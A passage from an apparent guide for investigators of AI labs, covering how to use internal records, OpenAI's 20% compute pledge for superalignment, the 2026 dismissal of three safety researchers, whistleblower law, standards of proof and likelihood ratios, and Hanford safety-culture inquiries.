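| Sign-offs and waivers (permissions to skip a required step) | Interference with sign-off | Who approved the launch, and which tests were unfinished | The approver may not have read the file, or may have acted on orders |
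| Risk-committee minutes | Direct instruction; interference with sign-off | What the committee knew, and whether anyone objected | Minutes often give the decision and leave out the argument |
| Computing and staff allocations | Withheld resources | What a team requested, received and used | Chips may arrive too late to be useful, and "safety" may cover unrelated work |
| Bonus criteria | Penalties for objecting | Whether a late launch costs staff money | Managers may award bonuses on other grounds |
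| Chat and email | All five forms | Orders, objections, and reasons people gave at the time | A joke can look like an order, and careful people use the phone |

Sign-offs are especially useful when people disagree about what a committee approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. The committee's sign-offs could show how many enhancements it approved, but not whether Altman lied or was mistaken.

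Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made a similar claim under oath in Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When asked, she said she did not believe he was telling the truth.

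Altman said at the trial, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyer then named four witnesses, including Murati and Toner, who had accused Altman of lying or of misleading them. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman said he was unaware of their testimony but disagreed with it. The jury did not rule on who was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026).

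### Rebuilding a timeline

In an invented case, testers planned 12 tests over 20 working days but had only eight days. The head of product had fixed the launch date beforehand. The investigator takes each event from a separate record and puts the events in order. Day 1 is the working day when testing should have begun.

| When | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks before day 1 | The head of product sets the launch for day 23 | Calendar edit history |
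| Four weeks before day 1 | Testers submit a plan for 12 tests on days 1 to 20 | Versions of the test plan |
| Day 1 | The model isn't ready, because training has overrun | Training log |
| Day 13 | Testers receive the model | Access log |
| Day 14 | The lead tester asks for 12 more days, and the head of product refuses | Email |
| Day 20 | The last test ends | Evaluation log |
| Day 21 | A vice-president approves the launch | Sign-off |
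| Day 23 | The company launches the model | Release log |

Training in this case ran 12 days late and the launch date did not change, so the testers lost all 12 days. Nobody ordered a shorter round of testing, and an investigator who looked only for such an order would miss the lost time. The email on day 14 matters most, because by then the head of product knew how keeping the date would affect testing.

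Logs kept in different time zones can make events appear out of order. Suppose a London log shows a test ending at 1 a.m. on Tuesday and a San Francisco log shows an approval at 6 p.m. on Monday. The approval came an hour after the test ended, but the logged times make it look earlier. The investigator should convert every time to one zone before accusing anybody of approving an unfinished test.

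The number of working days is also a crude measure of effort. Five testers working for 20 days put in 100 person-days, and 12 testers working for eight days put in 96. If the company added testers, it may have lost very little testing effort. Some tests still need calendar time, for instance when an expert has to study Monday's results before deciding what to try on Tuesday.

### Looking for a reason for each omission

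Next, the investigator compares the plan with the tests that ran. The log contains seven of the 12 planned tests. The company completed ten out of ten for one earlier release and ten out of 11 for another, so five missing tests is unusual. The investigator then looks for a reason for each, and for the date on which somebody recorded it:

- Automated versions replaced two of the tests. A month before training overran, staff had run both versions on an older model and got similar results.
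- One test duplicated another, and the testers had crossed it out before the delay.
- One has a waiver that describes it as low priority, but the approver signed the waiver two days after the launch.
- One, a second round of biological-weapons tests, has no recorded reason.

The first three omissions have good explanations, provided that the automated tests also ran on the new model. That leaves two tests to investigate. Saying that managers cut five of the 12 tests would have been a serious overstatement, though the biological-weapons test alone could matter more than the other four combined.

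Any of these findings would clear the managers of dropping the two tests to keep the launch date:

- Both tests ran on the release version, and the log lists them under other names.
- The testers dropped both before they knew about the delay, and say in private interviews that it was their own choice.
- Before the launch, somebody who does not report to the head of product judged that the tests could safely wait, for example because only a few customers would have access until they were finished.

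An early launch date shouldn't by itself count as evidence that managers pressed staff to put safety second, since companies routinely set early dates. Records showing that the managers postponed a previous launch when testers asked would help their case.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A dispute about computing power at OpenAI shows why it matters which record investigators check. In July 2023 the company set up its Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date". Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

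OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six sources familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received close to 20%. They said it got far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but the sources said senior staff routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

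Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024). These two named accounts support the general complaint, but neither gives a percentage. Outsiders can't tell whether either man was among Kahn's six sources.

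In 2024 a group of senators asked OpenAI how it would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it would not, what percentage it was dedicating (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years and had always meant it for safety work across the company, not for one team, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Sam Altman also spoke of "at least 20%" for company-wide safety efforts, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024).

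So the sources and the company could both be telling the truth about the numbers while counting different work. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing power by July 2023 and therefore owed 200 over four years. At an even pace it would have used about 42 by May 2024, ten months later. With invented figures for what each group used, the answer depends on whose work counts:

| Whose work counts | Units used by May 2024 | Enough for an even pace? | Ledger that would settle it |
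|---|---|---|---|
| The Superalignment team | 8 | No | The team's quarterly budgets, flex requests and actual use |
| Anyone working on superintelligence alignment | 20 | No | Use by project across the company, with a description of each project |
| All safety work | 50 | Yes | Everything the company files under "safety", with its definition |

The original wording fits the second row best. OpenAI promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected "many teams to contribute", so the new team had no clear right to all of it. But OpenAI also described that team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. This makes it hard to read the pledge as covering all safety work, which is how the company read it a year later.

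One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the 20% would come as 5% a year for four years, or as 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth. If most of it was due in the fourth year, no ledger from 2024 could prove a breach, because the four years run until July 2027. An investigator would want the internal plan for spreading the 20%. If nobody had written one, that would be evidence about how seriously managers took the pledge.

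OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, although people often repeat this as 20% of all its computing power. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. To calculate that amount, an investigator would need records of the chip purchases and cloud contracts OpenAI had signed by that July, and would have to decide whether chips it had ordered but not received were "secured".

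Recorded safety spending, if defined broadly, can also rise without helping researchers. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began using a new system to monitor its riskiest work, which increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by about 20%. This 20% is unrelated to the pledge, and OpenAI may not count it towards the total. If it did, its records would show more spending on safety even if alignment researchers had received no additional computing power.

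The refused flex requests are worth investigating whether or not OpenAI broke its pledge. A list of all flex requests, with the team, date, amount and decision for each, would show whether OpenAI refused product teams just as often. The dates would also help resolve a disagreement among Kahn's sources. Five said the problems got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said they had existed from the start.

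### Missing and selected records

If managers made a decision aloud and nobody wrote it down, an investigator can still look for evidence of the conversation, such as a calendar invitation or a test cancelled 20 minutes after the meeting. This evidence can support a witness's account of when the conversation took place, but not of what anyone said.

Disappearing messages cause a similar problem. In 2023 a US federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve staff chats for a lawsuit by Epic Games. Many of the chats were automatically deleted after 24 hours. The judge allowed the jury to infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. A court can order a company to preserve records and penalise it for destroying them, but a private investigator usually has to rely on the access agreement.

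If the company deleted messages before the inquiry began, the investigator should check whether an ordinary retention rule explains the deletions. Deletions under a rule that removes everybody's chats after 30 days are weak evidence of concealment. The evidence is stronger if a manager turned on deletion for one launch channel the day after a tester objected there.

Lawyers' advice may be privileged, but the underlying facts generally aren't. In a case like the one Murati described, a company could withhold what its lawyers said about bypassing the safety board, but the investigator could still ask whether the board met, which model it reviewed and when the company released that model.

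Records that the company selects can mislead investigators even if every one is genuine. Suppose a lab planned 200 tests over two years and ten have no results. If the company picks 20 files to show how well its process works, it may pick none of the ten. A random sample of 20 has a 66% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 50 has a 95% chance. Querying the test system directly for all 200 is better still. The investigator should write the query or watch an engineer run it, because a filter such as "completed tests only" would remove the ten tests without results.

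The investigator should also check the published safety report and the computing logs against each other. They look for each reported test in the logs, which may expose a result for a test that was never run. They then look for each logged test in the report, which may expose a bad result that the company left out.

Metadata, the information a system stores about a file, can reveal that someone wrote a document after the date it bears. If a waiver is dated before the launch but the file's history begins a week after the launch, the approver needs to explain the discrepancy. The reason may be innocent, since moving files to a new system can reset their creation dates. An old backup or an email with the waiver attached would help establish when it was written.

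Staff who expect an audit may write with the auditor in mind. If a manager writes a memo headed "Rationale for streamlined testing" after an inquiry begins, it mostly shows what the manager wants outsiders to think. People are usually more candid in records they needed for their daily work, such as requests for chips or complaints about a broken tool. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of just validating the approach a company has chosen.

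A company may object that some records are too sensitive to hand over. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team read them on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI summarise them. A summary might work for a computing ledger, but it is a poor substitute for the record of an argument between a tester and her manager, where the exact words may be the evidence. If the company insists on summaries, the investigator should choose the AI's instructions and compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

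### Why the reason is often missing

Even complete records may not show why a company cancelled a safety test. The log entry "test cancelled" looks the same whether a manager cancelled the test for fear of losing to a rival or a tester decided it was useless. Where a form asks for a reason, a busy employee may choose "low priority" from a menu, and a manager can choose it to hide the real reason.

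In Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He attributed the fall to people "individually giving up". Investigators could use payroll records to confirm the numbers and dates, but not to determine whether people left in despair, for better pay, or because a manager had pushed them out.

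Later decisions sometimes help explain earlier ones. Suppose a manager cancelled a test as "low value", then brought it back when an unrelated delay gave the team two spare weeks. Lack of time would then be a more likely reason for the cancellation than lack of value. The investigator should show the manager the records of both decisions and ask what changed.

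## Investigating claims that staff were punished for raising safety concerns

To find out whether a company punished an employee for raising a concern, an investigator has to work out what would have happened to her if she had kept quiet.

### What an investigator has to show

A claim of retaliation has four elements:

1. The employee raised a safety concern.
2. Someone who influenced the decision to penalise her knew about the concern.
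3. She suffered a penalty, such as a dismissal, a transfer or a low rating.
4. The concern contributed to the penalty.

It can be harder than it looks to establish whether the people behind a penalty knew about the safety concern. An HR manager who signs a dismissal letter may never have heard of the concern, while the supervisor who recommended the dismissal heard it at length. The investigator should therefore ask who first suggested the penalty, and when.

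The fourth element causes most of the disputes. Under many US whistleblower laws, the test is whether the concern was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The leading case is *Murray v. UBS Securities*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 2024. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He said traders had pressed him to write what suited their business. He complained to his supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review. Soon afterwards, the supervisor recommended removing him. UBS dismissed Murray and said it was cutting jobs.

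A jury found for Murray. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to prove this. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report certain kinds of corporate fraud, an employee has to show that the complaint more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The employer can still win if it proves by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

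In 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial in Murray's case because the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. In the appeals court's view, the complaint must actually have contributed to the decision, and it is not enough that complaints of that kind tend to contribute.

In an invented example, a lab dismisses everyone who scores below 60 in a performance review. After a tester objects to a launch, her manager takes seven points off her score for being "difficult". If her score falls from 62 to 55, she lost her job because of the objection. If it falls from 52 to 45, the objection still affected her score, but the lab would have dismissed her anyway and has a good defence if it can prove that her score was 52 before the deduction.

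An employee can win under this test even if the company's stated reason is true, because a real breach of policy and a safety complaint can both contribute to a dismissal. Evidence that the stated reason is a pretext makes her case much stronger, but she doesn't always need it.

### Which AI safety concerns the law covers

No federal law specifically protected AI whistleblowers in early November 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still pending after he tried to speed it through the Senate in September, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

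Until something like it passes, staff have to rely on laws with other purposes and on the laws of individual states. The main ones are:

| Law | What it covers | Main gap for AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Reports of fraud on shareholders and some other frauds, at listed companies and their contractors | A rushed test matters only if it is part of a fraud, such as misleading investors |
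| Defence contractor law (federal) | Reports by contractors' staff of serious mismanagement of a Pentagon contract, or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The lab needs a Pentagon contract, and a court may expect the danger to relate to it |
| SB 53 (California) | Reports by certain safety staff of a breach of the Act or a specific danger of catastrophe | It leaves out most staff and most kinds of pressure |
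| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Reports of anything the employee reasonably believes breaks a law | Rushing a test is often legal |
| Labor Law section 740 (New York) | Reports of a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The danger may be hard to show for a model that nobody has released |

Both California laws use the contributing-factor test and require the employer to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence.

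Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that laws protecting people who report crimes don't help staff who fear something that isn't yet illegal. The laws also protect only reports made to certain recipients. California's laws cover reports to the government, to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

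An inquiry does not have to adopt these limits. It can find that a company punished someone for raising a concern and say separately whether that was illegal.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. A later Journal article, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account.

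All three had been openly critical. Balesni and colleagues had proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Balesni says he discussed this with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says he warned internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang had signed the July letter on pacing AI development.

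On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, of being the leaker, and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on the messaging app Signal. They found some researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

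The researchers described what OpenAI had told them in posts on X and in interviews.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups and used disappearing messages | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he shared nothing confidential |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
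| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake, and reported it at once |

Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for violating "clear policies" on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company as citing a "significant breach of trust". thezvi reads OpenAI's reply as referring to a further breach that the researchers left out of their statements.

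OpenAI hasn't said publicly what that breach was. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email as such, which makes the reason she says she was given harder to understand. Perhaps OpenAI objected to something she did with an email, but it hasn't said so.

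Neither side appears to have published the Signal messages, and some may no longer exist. OpenAI has not released its investigation report, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation.

### Five tests for pretext

A short gap between a concern and a dismissal suggests a connection but seldom proves one. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing of the October dismissals fits both sides' accounts. The researchers had been raising concerns for months, but OpenAI acted only after a leak. An investigator would check whether any manager had discussed removing them before 1 September. If so, the leak may have been an opportunity to dismiss them rather than the cause.

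A company that keeps changing its explanation may be looking for one that will work. OpenAI's public explanation has been fairly consistent. The company cited mishandled information on 1 October and again on 9 October, when it also referred to a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). But a phrase like "mishandled information" can describe many kinds of conduct.

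The details are less consistent. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* cites the Journal's sources as saying that OpenAI told staff the three had shared information with a safety organisation. Korbak says his managers gave METR as the only reason. Yet Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* reports that OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. These could be partial versions of one explanation. Notes from the dismissal meetings would show whether OpenAI already had the further breach in mind.

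The best comparison is with a colleague who broke the same rule but had never raised a safety concern. Good candidates include the other people the security team questioned and anyone who used Signal to talk to suppliers or job applicants. The colleagues who worked on Balesni's proposal are also a useful comparison. If they all kept their jobs, he probably didn't lose his job because of the proposal alone.

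OpenAI has fired alleged leakers before. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner's case is weak evidence that OpenAI treats all leakers alike, because he says the company really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. He also says OpenAI told him exactly which action got him fired, while the three researchers say they were given no such explanation.

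The investigator then checks whether the written policy in force when the messages were sent banned Signal or just didn't mention it. Staff could break an unwritten rule without knowing it, particularly if their managers used Signal too. In their letter to OpenAI's leadership, the researchers say they acted "within the working norms of the time" and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. METR had also hired Greenblatt to help with its investigation, so Korbak could have had permission to discuss the attack with him but not the design of Astra.

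OpenAI may also have had a legal reason to object to disappearing messages. In August a group of Republican state attorneys general warned the company to preserve its records of the attack, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. If Korbak's messages about the attack were being automatically deleted after that date, the company's lawyers could have been alarmed regardless of his views on safety. OpenAI is not publicly known to have given this reason.

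Finally, the investigator checks whether the company followed its normal procedure. California generally bars employers from demanding to see employees' personal messages, except when they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. So if the researchers worked in California, the phone inspections may have been lawful. It matters more whether the three could respond to the findings before OpenAI decided to dismiss them, and whether OpenAI usually gives dismissed staff written reasons. The simultaneous meetings show that OpenAI had planned the dismissals, but any company that feared a leak might schedule them that way.

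OpenAI's managers could also have sincerely but wrongly believed that the three had leaked secrets, in which case the dismissals were unjust but not necessarily retaliatory. But if managers suspected Korbak because he had argued for giving METR more access, his concern would have contributed to his dismissal even if nobody set out to punish him for it.

### Inquiries since the dismissals

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three dismissed staff had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual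 members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not compel a reply.

The lawmakers also raised an allegation that may be easier to test. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. If the warnings and replies were in writing, they would be direct evidence about internal pressure, whatever the reason for the October dismissals.

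California's lawsuit of 16 November also blames OpenAI's culture, but it is about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the court can decide the case without ruling on why OpenAI dismissed anyone. None of the three researchers is publicly known to have sued.

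### Documents that would decide the question

The public evidence does not establish whether OpenAI retaliated. These documents would probably settle most of it:

| Document | Supports the researchers if | Supports OpenAI if |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers' messages since June | They complain about the three's advocacy or discuss removing them before the leak | They discuss only the leak and specific breaches |
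| The security team's case file | It starts with the researchers' views or their contact with METR | It starts with evidence such as file access, and follows it wherever it leads |
| Policies and permissions for outside contact | They allowed the contacts, or were silent about Signal | They clearly banned what the researchers did |
| Slack logs and any surviving Signal messages | They contain nothing confidential | They contain secrets that the researchers had no permission to share |
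| Mailbox logs and Wang's request to IT | They show one mistaken opening and an ignored request | They show repeated reading after her need for access had ended |
| Other cases of mishandled information | Staff who had raised no concerns got warnings | Staff who had raised no concerns also lost their jobs |

Investigators need to make a separate finding for each researcher, because the evidence may differ and OpenAI could have had a sound reason to dismiss one but not another.

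### Testing for a chilling effect

A lawful dismissal can still frighten other staff. If OpenAI had a good reason but kept it secret, colleagues who saw three critics leave on one day might reasonably decide to keep quiet. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. His evidence is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, but an investigator could check it by interviewing those colleagues. According to KJZZ, a research leader told OpenAI's staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The investigator could also ask staff whether they believed this.

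The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, treats fear of raising concerns as a separate problem from illegal retaliation. In March 2016 it wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the government-owned company that runs the Watts Bar nuclear plant, about a "chilled work environment" in the plant's operations department. The letter relied largely on what staff had told the NRC. Operators feared retaliation for raising concerns, and felt that managers outside the control room had too much influence over decisions inside it. Because the NRC was assessing whether staff felt free to speak, it did not have to prove that TVA had illegally punished anyone.

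The NRC called on TVA to submit a plan for fixing the problem and to discuss it at a public meeting. The letter imposed no fine, but it came only months after the plant's disputed startup in November 2015. The NRC did not propose a fine until 2020, when it sought about $900,000 over the startup and inaccurate information TVA had given about it. An inquiry at a lab could likewise report a chilling effect while still investigating the dismissal, although it could not compel the company to act.

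The simplest way to measure a chilling effect is to look for a change in what people do. Suppose safety staff at a lab raise 40 objections in launch discussions in the three months before a dismissal and 22 in the three months after, while objections from product staff fall from 30 to 28. The larger fall among safety staff is consistent with fear, but there may also have been fewer launches to object to, so the investigator should compare objections per launch. In the survey, the investigator can also ask staff whether they have kept any concerns to themselves since the dismissal, and why.

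Investigators need to check separately whether staff have become afraid to talk to evaluators. A drop in contact with METR wouldn't show this, because contact would have fallen anyway after METR finished its work on the Hugging Face attack. Investigators can learn more by asking staff whether they have turned down or postponed a conversation that their work required.

### Rules for contact with outside evaluators

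Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. The researchers' letter asks OpenAI to do this "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as thezvi quotes it. Clear rules aren't enough, since OpenAI's later terms for Apollo are clear but still stop unlisted staff from approaching the assessors privately.

Companies do have secrets to protect, and Anthropic's terms for METR, which list what staff may not share, are a useful starting point. A fuller set of rules might look like this:

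1. The company tells staff in writing which evaluators they may talk to and which subjects are off limits. If someone works for two outside groups, the permission says which role it covers.
2. Staff use an approved channel that keeps messages for technical discussions. For concerns about managers they have a private channel, whose records the evaluator holds and the company cannot read.
3. A named person answers questions about what staff may share within two working days and keeps the answers. An employee who follows that advice cannot later face punishment for it.
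4. An employee who shares something by mistake and reports it promptly gets a correction, not a dismissal, unless the breach was deliberate or did serious harm.
5. Before the company dismisses anyone who has worked with an evaluator in the past year, an independent director reviews the evidence. The employee receives the specific allegation in writing and has time to answer it.
6. The company tells the evaluator when it removes one of its contacts, and the evaluator may publish that fact.

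## Weighing conflicting evidence and wording the finding

By the end of an inquiry, an investigator usually has evidence on both sides. For example, two testers may say that the head of product pressed them to drop a safety test, and the log may show that the test never ran, while several managers deny that anyone was pressured. Whether this is enough for a finding depends on how much proof the inquiry requires.

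### Standards of proof

Three standards are relevant to an inquiry of this kind:

- *Reasonable suspicion* means that specific facts would lead a sensible person to suspect something. It justifies opening an inquiry or asking for records, but not a finding against anyone.
- *Balance of probabilities*, which US lawyers call preponderance of the evidence, means that the claim is more likely true than false. Civil courts and workplace investigators normally use it.
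- *Clear and convincing evidence* means that the claim is highly probable. Courts don't give it a number, though lawyers who do often say about 75%.

A claim that is 65% likely on the evidence meets the "balance of probabilities" standard but not the "clear and convincing" standard. An investigator who picks the standard after weighing the evidence can reach whichever answer they prefer, perhaps without noticing that they preferred one, so the inquiry has to choose the standard beforehand and put it in writing.

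The standard of proof should depend on how much harm a mistaken finding would do. Wrongly naming a manager could end that person's career, so investigators can reasonably require clear and convincing evidence before naming one. If a finding would only lead the lab to rerun a test, the balance of probabilities is enough. Investigators can use both standards in one inquiry if they state in advance which findings each applies to.

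The standard also has to apply to the whole claim. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the head of product refused extra time, an 80% chance that testers dropped the test as a result, and an 80% chance that the test mattered. If the three are unrelated, the chance that all are true is only 51%. The full accusation then barely meets the balance of probabilities, even though each part meets it comfortably.

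### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a tester would give the account she did if the head of product had pressed her, and a 10% chance if he hadn't. The ratio is 3. Evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and does neither if the ratio is 1.

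A ratio of 3 does not make the claim three times as likely as not, because the result also depends on how likely the claim was to begin with. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

In this example the investigator starts at 30%, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. All the numbers are illustrative.

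| Evidence, added in order | Likelihood ratio | If the two accounts are independent | If both repeat one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 30% | 30% |
| Two testers' accounts | 3 each if independent, 3 in total if not | 79% | 56% |
| An unexplained cut in the test record | 4 | 94% | 84% |
| Managers' denials, with company lawyers in the room | 0.7 | 92% | 78% |

The denials have a likelihood ratio close to 1 because managers would probably deny the claim in front of company lawyers whether or not it was true. If 90% of innocent managers and 63% of guilty ones would deny it, the ratio is 0.63/0.90, or 0.7.

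In this example, the independence of the testers' accounts matters much more than the managers' denials. The denials lower the result by two points in one column and six in the other, while the final gap between the columns is 14 points. It would take about three separate sets of denials, each with a ratio of 0.7, to cancel out one independent account. So an investigator would learn more by finding out where each tester got her story than by arguing over how sincere the managers sounded. Private interviews would make the denials more informative. If the ratio fell to 0.3, the final figures would be 82% and 61%.

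The test log should also be independent of the accounts. If a tester knows about the missing test only because she read the log, multiplying the likelihood ratios for her account and the log counts the log twice.

The starting figure is a judgement, because nobody knows how often such claims at AI labs are true. With a start of 10% instead of 30%, the same evidence gives 74% if the accounts are independent and 48% if both repeat one source. The ratios are guesses too. If each account has a ratio from 2 to 4, the record from 2 to 6 and the denials from 0.5 to 0.9, a start of 30% gives between 63% and 97% with independent accounts, and between 46% and 90% with a single source. An investigator can use the calculation to see which doubts affect the result most, but should not publish "92%" as a measured probability.

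### Three inquiries at Hanford

Honest inquiries into the same workplace can reach different conclusions. The Hanford Site in Washington state holds about 53 million gallons of radioactive waste from making plutonium for weapons. The US Department of Energy hired the engineering company Bechtel to build a plant there to turn the waste into glass. On 1 July 2010, Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager employed by a contractor, raised safety concerns at a meeting, and the next day he was off the project.

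He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees the department's nuclear sites. The Board and the department's own safety oversight office both began inquiries that summer, and the office carried out another in late 2011.

| | Department, October 2010 | Board, June 2011 | Department, January 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | More than 250, with managers and staff | 45 witnesses, some under oath in closed hearings | 37 focus groups without managers, and 25 individual interviews |
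| Documents and other evidence | Procedures, records of selected technical issues, and meetings that reviewers watched | More than 30,000 pages | Documents, observation of work, and staff surveys |
| Scope | How the project managed safety concerns | Whether Tamosaitis's claims about safety culture pointed to a danger | Staff behaviour and perceptions, and progress since 2010 |
| Conclusion | A framework for a strong safety culture, though some staff feared retaliation | A flawed safety culture in which managers suppressed technical dissent | Reluctance to raise concerns among federal and contractor staff, with fear of retaliation in some contractor groups |

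The Department of Energy's *Independent Review of Nuclear Safety Culture at the Hanford Site* (2010) reports that most interviewees were comfortable raising safety concerns, but some said managers had told them not to file a problem report without clearing it first. The reviewers judged Bechtel's formal processes for handling concerns generally effective. Winokur (2011), in *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*, set out the Board's view that they were ineffective, because staff seldom used them and some did not trust them. The two inquiries disagreed mainly about which facts mattered, since an organisation can have good procedures that people are afraid to use.

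They also gathered testimony under different conditions. According to the Board, managers had escorted staff to the department's 2010 interviews. Favourable answers given under those conditions are weak evidence, like the denials in front of lawyers. For the same reason, when staff told those interviewers that they feared retaliation, their statements deserve extra weight.

The Board looked into particular events, some of which the 2010 reviewers could not have covered. For instance, in October 2010, after the department's interviews had finished, a safety expert's testimony at a public hearing conflicted with the department's position. Several witnesses told the Board that senior officials then reprimanded the expert. The witnesses differed on the exact words but agreed that the officials were hostile, and a senior official confirmed the expert's concerns.

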